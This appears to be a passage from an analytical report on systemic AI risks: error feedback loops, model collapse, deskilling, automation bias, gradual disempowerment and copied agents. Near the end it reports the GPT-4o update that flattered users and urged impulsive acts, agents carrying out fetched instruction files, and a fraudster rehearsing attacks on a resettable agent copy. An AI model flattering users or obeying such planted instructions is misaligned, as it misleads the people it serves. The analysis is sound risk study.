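The providers have not identified a common cause. The most likely explanation is that one fault in Memphis hit Grok and Claude, and that OpenAI had a separate problem the same morning. All three services recovered within hours, so this was not a systemic failure. But a company that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT had neither service for at least half an hour.

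### Rented computers and private power

Anthropic depends on a competitor, SpaceXAI, for computers it leases in Memphis. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, has described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. He has also reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk. A provider could therefore lose capacity even if no machine broke down, and its users could crowd onto other services.

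Google and the coding company Cursor have also signed agreements for SpaceX's computing power, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai). Buying from two of these companies may therefore spread the risk less than it seems to, because they share a supplier.

Many AI companies also want to generate their own electricity, because a connection to the grid can take years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 59 data centres with plans to do this, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. A data centre with its own turbines could keep running through a blackout like Spain's, but without a grid connection it would have no backup if the turbines failed.

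AI computing strains turbines because its demand for power rises and falls sharply. Gas turbines at the Colossus site developed cracks, according to a person interviewed for Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), and batteries now smooth the swings. Turbines have also cracked at much smaller data centres in Britain. SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed what failed on 3 September, so there is no reason to blame the turbines for that outage. But if many sites put the same strain on similar equipment, their generators could wear out at about the same time even though no cable connects them.

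### Where the comparison with a grid breaks down

The software failures took about as long to fix as the power failure, or longer, even though software usually seems easier to restore than physical equipment. The Iberian grid took 12 to 16 hours to recover, AWS took 14 and a half, and the last of CrowdStrike's customers took more than a week. Spain's generators disconnected before the high voltage could wreck them, so operators had to restart the grid but not rebuild it. Recovery from the CrowdStrike failure was slower partly because many customers had to get to their machines one by one.

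Recovery is slowest when a large piece of equipment has to be replaced. A new turbine or transformer can take months to arrive, while a company that loses a data centre can copy its model to other computers in hours. The company still has to find spare computers, which would be difficult if its competitors were already running at 105% of capacity.

A more important difference is that an AI service can keep running while it gives wrong answers. This has no real equivalent in a grid, because anyone with a meter can check the voltage and frequency, and generators disconnect automatically when either goes too far out of range.

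Backup systems often respond only when something stops working. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site was designed to bypass the system that held account information if that system failed to respond, but it returned invalid responses instead. The site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

A hospital that switches to a second AI model whenever the first goes offline has the same weakness. If an update makes the first model misread drug doses, the model still replies at its usual speed and the provider's status page shows no outage, so the hospital has no reason to switch. Even after the provider fixes the model, the wrong doses remain in patients' records, where doctors and other AI systems will keep reading them.

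## Feedback between AI output and human knowledge

A wrong dose that stays in patients' records can mislead the next doctor. If a hospital later trains a model on those records, the model also learns the dose as if a doctor had chosen it, and may recommend it for other patients. The same loop exists on a far larger scale on the public internet, where language models learn from what people publish, people write new text with the models' help, and developers train the next models on that text.

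### The amplification factor

The damage depends largely on how many errors survive each trip around the loop. The amplification factor, a, is the share of an error in one round that reappears in the next. If new mistakes add an error e in every round, then

error next round = a × error this round + e

Suppose the editors of a medical handbook revise it every year with the help of AI. The handbook starts without mistakes, and each edition introduces new ones in 1% of its entries (e = 0.01). The editors catch a fifth of the old mistakes each year (a = 0.8). The share of wrong entries is 1% in the first year, 1.8% in the second and 2.4% in the third. It levels off at e/(1 − a), or 5%, where the editors remove as many mistakes as they add. If they catch only one old mistake in twenty (a = 0.95), the share levels off at 20%.

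If a equals one, nobody catches any mistakes and the error grows by one point a year. The value of a can exceed one if mistakes multiply, for example because other websites repeat them and the editors treat those websites as sources. The error then grows faster and faster, at least until little correct material remains.

| Amplification factor | Error after 2 years | Error after 10 years | Final level |
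|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 1.95% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 1.05 | 2.05% | 12.6% | No limit |

The three handbooks are almost equally reliable after two years, so early measurements would say little about which of them was in trouble.

### A threshold for people and AI together

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, derive a threshold of this kind for a whole society. In their model, people get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors that people pass on grow by a factor α as others repeat them. A share δ of all errors disappears because people check or forget them, and a regulator can filter out a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. The AI then retrains partly on what people believe. Errors die out if and only if

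(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1

Suppose repetition multiplies errors by 1.5, checking removes 20% of them, and people get 30% of their information from AI. Without a filter, errors are multiplied by 0.8 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3), or 1.08, so they grow. To stop that growth, the regulator has to filter out more than a third of the AI's errors.

Bos and Bosi's formula doesn't support their conclusion that a society needs more filtering as it relies more on AI. If checking is strong enough to contain the errors that people spread among themselves, the left side stays below one at any level of AI use, so no filter is needed. If checking is weaker than that, more AI use reduces the filtering required. In the example, the regulator has to remove 75% of the AI's errors when people get 20% of their information from AI, and none once they get more than half from it. This happens because time with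 AI replaces time with other people, and in this model people multiply errors while the AI only repeats them. A real AI system that picks which posts people see could raise α.

The formula gives a better reason to worry about a decline in checking. If repetition multiplies errors by 1.2 and people get 30% of their information from AI, the left side rises from 0.91 to 1.03 when the share of errors removed by checking falls from 20% to 10%. People may check less because AI answers are convenient, or because they have lost the skill. Bos and Bosi also assume that people put more effort into checking when others do, so a decline could lead to further decline.

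When people mostly listen to others like themselves, correction is slower. Suppose an error starts in one of two equally large communities, ignoring repetition and checking. If people give 30% of their attention to the other community, the gap between the two communities' errors shrinks by 60% each round, and 1% of it remains after five rounds. If they give 5%, the gap shrinks by 10% each round, and 59% remains after five. The threshold is the same in both cases because grouping changes where the errors are, not whether the total grows. But an error that lingers in one community has more chances to enter the AI's training data. When a few central sources get most of the attention, filtering those sources helps more than spreading the same effort evenly.

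### Model collapse

Feedback can also cause model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Early on, a model loses information about rare things, such as unusual words or uncommon diseases. Later, its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

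*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the first stage with a die. In ten rolls, there is a 16% chance of never rolling a two. If that happens, a new die made to match those rolls will have no two, and neither will any later copy.

A bell curve shows the second stage. Take the distribution of people's heights, draw 100 heights from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 heights from the new curve, and so on. A common way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. This slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, and the sample is always at least as close to that as to the true average. With 100 heights, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds the expected share is

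0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If the standard deviation was 10 cm at first, it is now about 6 cm. Originally, one person in 44 was more than 20 cm taller than average. If the average hasn't moved, such people are about 50 times rarer under the new curve.

Correcting the underestimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100 doesn't prevent this. The expected variance then stays constant, but only because the variance grows a lot in a few runs. In a typical run it still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues proved that it eventually shrinks to zero.

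Researchers trained a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. The fifth version responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round's training data, performance declined only slightly.

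A similar loop can run without retraining. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and *RAG Collapse* reports that their answers collapse when the chatbots wrote those documents themselves. This loop could be much faster than one that depends on retraining, because a chatbot can find a page long before a developer trains a new model on it.

### Adding data instead of replacing them

The bell curve collapses because each round discards all earlier data. If the new heights are added to the old ones instead, the original 100 stay in the pool and each new batch has less effect. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected variance then never falls below 1 − 2/n times the original variance, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real heights, that is 98%, even if every later height comes from a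 model.

The result is better still if each batch contains some new real data. Turgeman and Tirer proved that any fixed share, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve to the true one, even if nobody can tell real data from generated data. But learning slows sharply once models generate more than half of each batch. The table shows how much the pool must grow to halve the squared error of the estimated average:

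| Generated share of each new batch | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |

In one simulation, models generated 90% of the new data. A pool of a million samples contained about 100,000 real ones, but because nobody had separated them from the generated ones, the pool was only about as informative as 100 real samples.

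Turgeman and Tirer trained an image generator repeatedly on mixtures of real and generated pictures. When each batch included real pictures, the generator's pictures became better than they were at the start, though the improvement eventually stopped if there were few real ones. With only generated pictures, the generator never improved, but it didn't get steadily worse.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data prevents model collapse under standard assumptions, but also constructs cases in which models still collapse arbitrarily fast. These cases are artificial, so they show that the protection depends on the assumptions, but not that real models violate them.

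Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) examined 28 prominent papers and found at least eight definitions, some of which conflict. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for example, applies the term when a model's error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model that learns mostly from generated text may have collapsed even while it improves.

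### How much of the web AI writes

Real training is closer to adding data than to replacing it, because old web pages remain available. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages, and on 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites in Internet Archive data.

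The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably false alarms. By early 2026 it flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Universities and government agencies may still be publishing mostly human text, or their staff may edit AI text well enough to escape detection.

New articles contain more AI text than the web as a whole. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the company Graphite classified 48% of new articles as mainly AI-generated two years after ChatGPT's release. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*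 (2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain AI text, but the figure is a projection and includes pages that AI only modified.

If half of new articles come from AI, new web text is close to the point at which learning slows in Turgeman and Tirer's model. That model describes bell curves, though, so the same threshold may not apply to language models. Developers also don't train on everything they find. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists data cleaning, watermarks on AI text, and policies on synthetic data among developers' defences, along with "blissful ignorance". Models have kept improving rapidly while AI text has spread, which is strong evidence that the loop hasn't caused a general collapse so far.

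A model's improvement in common subjects is weak evidence that it has kept rare knowledge. It can get better at mathematics and programming while forgetting a regional dialect or an uncommon crop disease, and few people would notice. Data cleaning may miss false claims in well-written articles because it removes text that looks bad.

The supply of new human knowledge may also shrink. Bos and Bosi cite 2024 research by Burtch and colleagues that links AI to lower participation in online knowledge communities. An answer to a programmer's question on a public forum helps other programmers and later models, but a chatbot's answer usually stays private, so nobody else can correct it.

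### Loss of variety in people's own work

People's own writing may also become more alike when they use AI, and a detector of AI text wouldn't necessarily reveal this. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from many experiments. People working with AI produced ideas that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than those of people working alone, but 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. If creativity scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI was more creative than about 61% of people without it.

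In the student prize essay *The Flattening*, Hatmi (2026) attributes both figures to a meta-analysis of 379 experimental conditions and calls the loss three times the gain. Holzner and colleagues actually report 127 effect sizes from 28 studies, and most of these compare AI with people working alone. The gain in creativity is based on 21 comparisons, and the loss of diversity on six experiments from four studies. The true loss could plausibly be from 0.40 to 1.33. Without one outlying experiment, the estimate is 0.66.

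A newer analysis with more data found a smaller effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the loss of variety at 0.33 standard deviations. The loss was larger when the task left people less freedom, and there were signs that it persisted after people stopped using AI. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* also reports a small loss outside the laboratory, in published essays and artworks.

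The smaller estimate is the better guide because it is based on about ten times as many measurements. But even a small effect could matter in a large network, since groups need members who think differently. If people's judgements become more alike in the same way, so that the correlation between their errors rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the largest possible effective number of judges falls from 20 to 10. The next models would then learn from the more uniform text these people write.

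### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change what people do before anyone trains a model on it. Suppose 10% of drivers would fill their tanks early on a given day without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads another 0.8% of drivers to do so. If a website forecasts 10%, then 18% fill up early. The next day it forecasts 18%, and 24.4% do. If it keeps forecasting the previous day's figure, its forecasts settle at 10%/(1 − 0.8), or 50%, by the same formula as the errors in the handbook. The forecast is then exactly right, although it causes four-fifths of the rush.

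Other forecasts prevent what they predict. If an app predicts a traffic jam and enough drivers take another road, the jam never forms. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of an influential forecaster, because a harmful forecast can come true and a useful one can turn out false.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that would have this problem on a global scale. Any person, institution or AI agent could register a prediction. AI tools would turn it into a precise claim with a date, a place and a probability, and simulations would calculate how the predictions affect one another. People could then search the predictions much as they search the web, for example to look up the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. The system would reward accurate forecasters and regularly update its forecasts as events unfolded.

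Zhang and colleagues recognise that the system would influence the future more as people came to trust it. A gloomy forecast might cause panic, a scramble for resources or resignation, and so come true. They would make forecasts conditional, for example by describing what will happen if nobody acts, and show several scenarios side by side. They would also use competing simulators and reward forecasters whose errors differ from others', because forecasters that rely on similar AI models could share blind spots. No single organisation would own the system, and anyone could audit it or set up a rival version.

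These safeguards address real dangers, but parts of the design undermine them. One of the two kinds of search returns the most likely future, and many users would probably look only at that answer. The system would also check facts by comparing independent online sources, which may be less independent than they look if the same model helped write them.

The hardest problem is scoring long-range forecasts. A forecast for 2050 can't be checked until then, so the system would judge it partly by how it compares with other people's forecasts. Zhang and colleagues call such scores provisional and admit that noise and sentiment could dominate them. If most forecasters used the same few models, each could earn a good score by repeating the others' forecasts. Governments and companies could then base more than two decades of decisions on a shared error before the actual outcome in 2050 revealed it.

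## Dependence on AI and the loss of human fallback

A network is more likely to catch a shared error if some people in it can still do the work without AI. Their skills are part of the network's fallback, along with staff, tools and stocks.

Suppose a hospital has twelve pharmacists who each work out 50 doses a day, and it then adopts AI. It can lose its human fallback in three ways. The pharmacists' skills may fade, so that they work slowly or make mistakes when the AI is down. The hospital may remove staff and tools, for example by cutting the team to five and throwing out its reference books. Those five could work out only 250 of the 600 doses in a day, even if they kept their skills. Or the pharmacists may lose the ability to check the AI's recommendations, because there are too many of them or the reasoning is too complicated. Patients may then get wrong doses even when the AI is running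 and every pharmacist is at work.

### Why the loss is hard to notice

Suppose the AI spots 90% of dangerous doses and a pharmacist, working independently, spots 70%. Together they miss 10% × 30%, or 3%. A few years later the AI spots 95% and the pharmacist only 50%, so they miss 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. The hospital's safety record has improved, although the pharmacist alone would now miss half of the dangerous doses. A short outage like the one in September 2026 reveals little of the pharmacist's decline, because a lot of work can wait a few hours.

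*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls the loss of existing skills the most visible kind of harm, because people start to do badly in assessments they used to pass. The loss is visible if someone tests them without AI, but such testing takes time and produces nothing the employer can sell. Tests may also miss people who never learned the skill because AI did the work that would have taught them, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". For example, a new pharmacist who has never worked out a dose by hand has no earlier score to compare with.

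### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known study of skill loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

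The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. The paper doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient stayed the same, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. More of the later patients were men, but that can't explain the fall because men have more adenomas.

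A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
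| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial was small, and its data are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. AI also hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. That would help a hospital that stops using AI permanently more than one that suffers a sudden outage, because the doctors in an outage would have been using AI the day before.

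Other evidence is mostly reassuring. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that detection of polyps without AI held up over three years. Training with AI can even leave a lasting gain. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, although they studied only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised stitching with AI guidance still did better than others when they worked without it.

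### Ten minutes of help

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than a before-and-after comparison, but most are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems to solve with or without GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. In the larger of two such experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. A smaller experiment found a gap of 17 points, but its method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated it.

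People who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. How they used the AI may explain only part of this gap, because people chose for themselves how to use it and the groups probably differed in other ways. Those who had access but ignored it scored 89%, well above the group without access, although neither group used AI.

A session of 10 to 15 minutes can hardly erase arithmetic that adults learned at school. People who let the AI do the work more likely missed some practice and put in less effort afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise warns that experiments of this kind don't establish a durable loss of skill.

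The habit of asking for answers also seems easy to change. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 704 people. Between problems, some saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success in a later test without AI by about half. Offering ten points for a problem solved without the AI's answer and one point for a problem solved with it had no detectable effect.

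A ban made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, and the less experienced ones did slightly better. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few programmers can have depended on it, and the same ban in 2026 would be a much harder test of whether they could work without it.

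### The checking bottleneck

One person can direct many agents but has limited time to check their work. Suppose an engineer has six hours a day for checking, each agent delivers eight pieces of work a day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. Each agent's work then needs two hours of checking, so the engineer can keep up with three agents. Checking ten agents' work would take 20 hours, so the engineer could either check 24 of their 80 pieces properly or spend four and a half minutes on each.

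If 5% of the pieces contain a serious mistake and a proper check catches 80% of those, the results are as follows:

| | Three agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces delivered per day | 24 | 80 |
| Hours needed to check everything | 6 | 20 |
| Serious mistakes made | 1.2 | 4 |
| Mistakes caught | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mistakes that get through | 0.24 | 3.04 |

Output rises a little more than threefold, while the number of mistakes that get through rises almost thirteenfold. To keep the delivered work as reliable as before, the agents would have to cut their error rate from 5% to about 1.3%. Three agents per person is already realistic for heavy users such as OpenAI's researchers.

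The example is too pessimistic if the engineer knows where mistakes are likely and checks those pieces first, or if automatic tests can find the mistakes. A second AI system could also do some of the checking, but it is least likely to catch the errors it shares with the first. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but they also give employers a reason to assign more of them to each person.

In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue that people who supervise many agents may end up approving plausible work without examining it. Their paper synthesizes other research and doesn't measure how often this happens. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that people who stand between a group of AI agents and everyone else become central to the network. If one of these people approves work without reading it, others in the network may still treat it as checked by a person.

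### When people accept wrong advice

Even people with enough time to check often accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. Radiologists have better reason to trust a system that is far more reliable.

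Training doesn't stop doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Doctors who could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on six written cases, compared with 73.3% for those who could consult advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it didn't measure how much the course helped.

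The pattern extends beyond medicine. In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, people who chose to consult a chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People were right about 46% of the time without AI, 71% when they had access to correct advice, and 31% when they had access to faulty advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that people with access to AI almost stopped admitting ignorance, although its advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

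More scepticism wouldn't necessarily help, because people also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and people overrode it in 30.5% of cases. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. People were therefore right in at most 64% of cases, and would have done better to accept all the AI's advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

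In one experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors made similar mistakes when they believed the wrong advice came from a human expert. But a mistaken human expert usually misleads far fewer people than a widely used model does.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence over their institutions while AI works well and nobody makes a mistake. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

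1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI can do more and more of this work, and competition pushes institutions to use it. A company that refuses may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a country that refuses may fall behind its neighbours.
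3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them. A strike by dockworkers, for example, has little force at a port that runs without them.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's position in others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written media can change what voters want.
5. Human influence could therefore shrink until people can't win it back, even if no AI seizes power and no single decision looks like a disaster.

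Some governments that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and may listen to them less. Norway is a counterexample, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

Pensioners are a possible counterexample to the third step. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote and because others care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on human workers, who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether governments would stay as generous if hardly anyone's work were needed. The argument therefore depends largely on how far institutions treat people well because they need them, rather than because of law, habit or sympathy.

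A second objection is that people would still own the companies and control the AI. If every system served its user, an ordinary citizen could cheaply have an excellent lawyer, accountant and lobbyist. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual systems with their users isn't enough. Each company's AI might obey its managers perfectly while competition forces all the managers towards choices that few people want. Ownership also protects only people who own something, and only while courts and governments enforce their rights.

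People could also notice the trend and vote to stop it. At least in the early stages, this is a strong objection to the claim that the process would be hard to reverse. The objection weakens as human fallback disappears, because a government can't credibly threaten to switch off a system if nobody else can do its work. The direction of change is plausible, but there is much less evidence about how far or how fast it would go.

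### What aviation did, and what practice would cost

Airlines have dealt with skill loss for longer than most industries. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the plane while flying by hand, and all 228 people on board died. US rules now require airline pilots to use simulators to practise flying slowly by hand, responding to unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall.

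Software companies may face a similar handover. Some engineers want AI agents to respond first when a system breaks and call a person only when they get stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that agents will one day try to repair a complex fault and make it worse. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done. They would also be less practiced, because the agents had been handling the ordinary faults.

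Practice has to cover the right skills. In a 2014 study of airline pilots, Casner and colleagues found that they could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. This is worrying for office work, where nearly all the skills are mental.

Elsewhere, the harm to patients when doctors practice without AI depends on how much AI helps those doctors. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. If those doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients per 1,000. Doctors could get some of the practice without this harm by using recorded examinations with known answers, as pilots do with simulators. For experienced doctors like those in Norway,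 whom AI didn't help, working without it might not harm patients at all.

Office staff who practice working without AI for half a day every two weeks spend 5% of their working time on it. If AI makes an employee ten times as productive, the employer loses 4.5% of that employee's output. Many companies can accept this loss, although a rival that skips the practice gains a small advantage. Practice maintains the staff's skills, but in an emergency they could still do only a tenth of the work they do with AI. A company that has come to rely on the tenfold output would need to decide in advance which tenth to do.

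## Failures with no counterpart in human groups

Airlines could deal with skill loss partly because they had past accidents to learn from. A network of people and AI may also fail in ways that no human group is known to have failed. People often make this claim about new technologies, so it needs a strict test.

A failure mode is new in kind if it needs a property that no human group has had. It is new in degree if it could happen among people and AI only makes it faster or larger. For example, a bank run through an app is new in degree. It takes hours instead of days, but depositors still withdraw their money because they expect others to. AI agents have many properties that no person has, such as running on computer chips, but a property counts only if the failure couldn't happen without it.

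### Members that can be copied

Operators can copy AI agents at will, so near-duplicates of a few agents could make up much of a network. Hemmatian and colleagues call this "a structural hazard with no analog in human groups". They are more cautious in their summary table, which lists the effect as a revision of earlier findings rather than a new one.

A small number of copies can do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 people make independent estimates and a website publishes the average. Someone then adds c copies of one agent, which is as accurate as a person but gives the same estimate every time. The effective number of judges becomes

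(100 + c)² / (100 + c²)

| Copies added | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 61 |
| 100 | 4.0 |
| 900 | 1.2 |

A company that adds agents to handle more work also gains weight in any average that includes them, even if nobody lies.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, showed how easily one operator can create many members. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts running them. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates of other messages.

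Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), by contrast, ruled out bot farms in *Form Without Function*. They looked at about 107,000 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents and found that nearly all of them controlled a single agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of these had a default picture and no description. Many registered agents also never posted, so the 1.5 million figure may be a poor measure of who took part in the conversation.

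People have swamped groups for centuries by stuffing ballot boxes, and more recently by running fake accounts. Swamping alone is therefore new in degree.

Resetting an AI agent also lets an attacker rehearse against it. Suppose a fraudster wants a company to pay a false invoice. A human clerk who rejects the first attempt will be suspicious of the next. But if an AI agent approves the invoices and the fraudster can run the same model, he can try 1,000 versions on his own copy and reset it after each one. If each version has a 0.5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. He then sends only a version that passed, perhaps to every company that uses the agent. It may still fail if a company has given its agent different instructions. This form of the failure has no counterpart in human groups, because a fraudster can't rehearse on an exact copy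 of a clerk.

### One update for every copy

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

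The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. The last stage of training rewards the model for answers that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

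The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial had the same weakness as the training, since people who have just been flattered may well give the response a thumbs-up. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

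OpenAI gives no figures for the harm. The episode was far from a systemic failure. The property that spread the fault also made it easy to correct, because one rollback fixed every copy, whereas nobody could retrain millions of human advisers in a day. But the rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

Shared instructions can have a similar effect even when the agents run on different models. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch instruction files from the platform and carry them out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the platform's activity before and after six changes to these files. After the instructions changed from checking in every few hours to every 30 minutes, posts multiplied faster than comments, and the share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32%. After a later redesign, posts fell by 48%. Moltbook was also growing and changing for other reasons,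 so the files may not explain all of this. Agents also ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on their checklist.

The GPT-4o update changed how every copy of the model in the new release responded to people, so the release contained no unchanged copy to compare them with. By contrast, when a company trains its staff badly, some employees miss the course, others ignore it, and any of them may notice that their colleagues have started to behave oddly. Human groups can also change their behaviour overnight. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967, but Swedish drivers knew about the change and could object to it.

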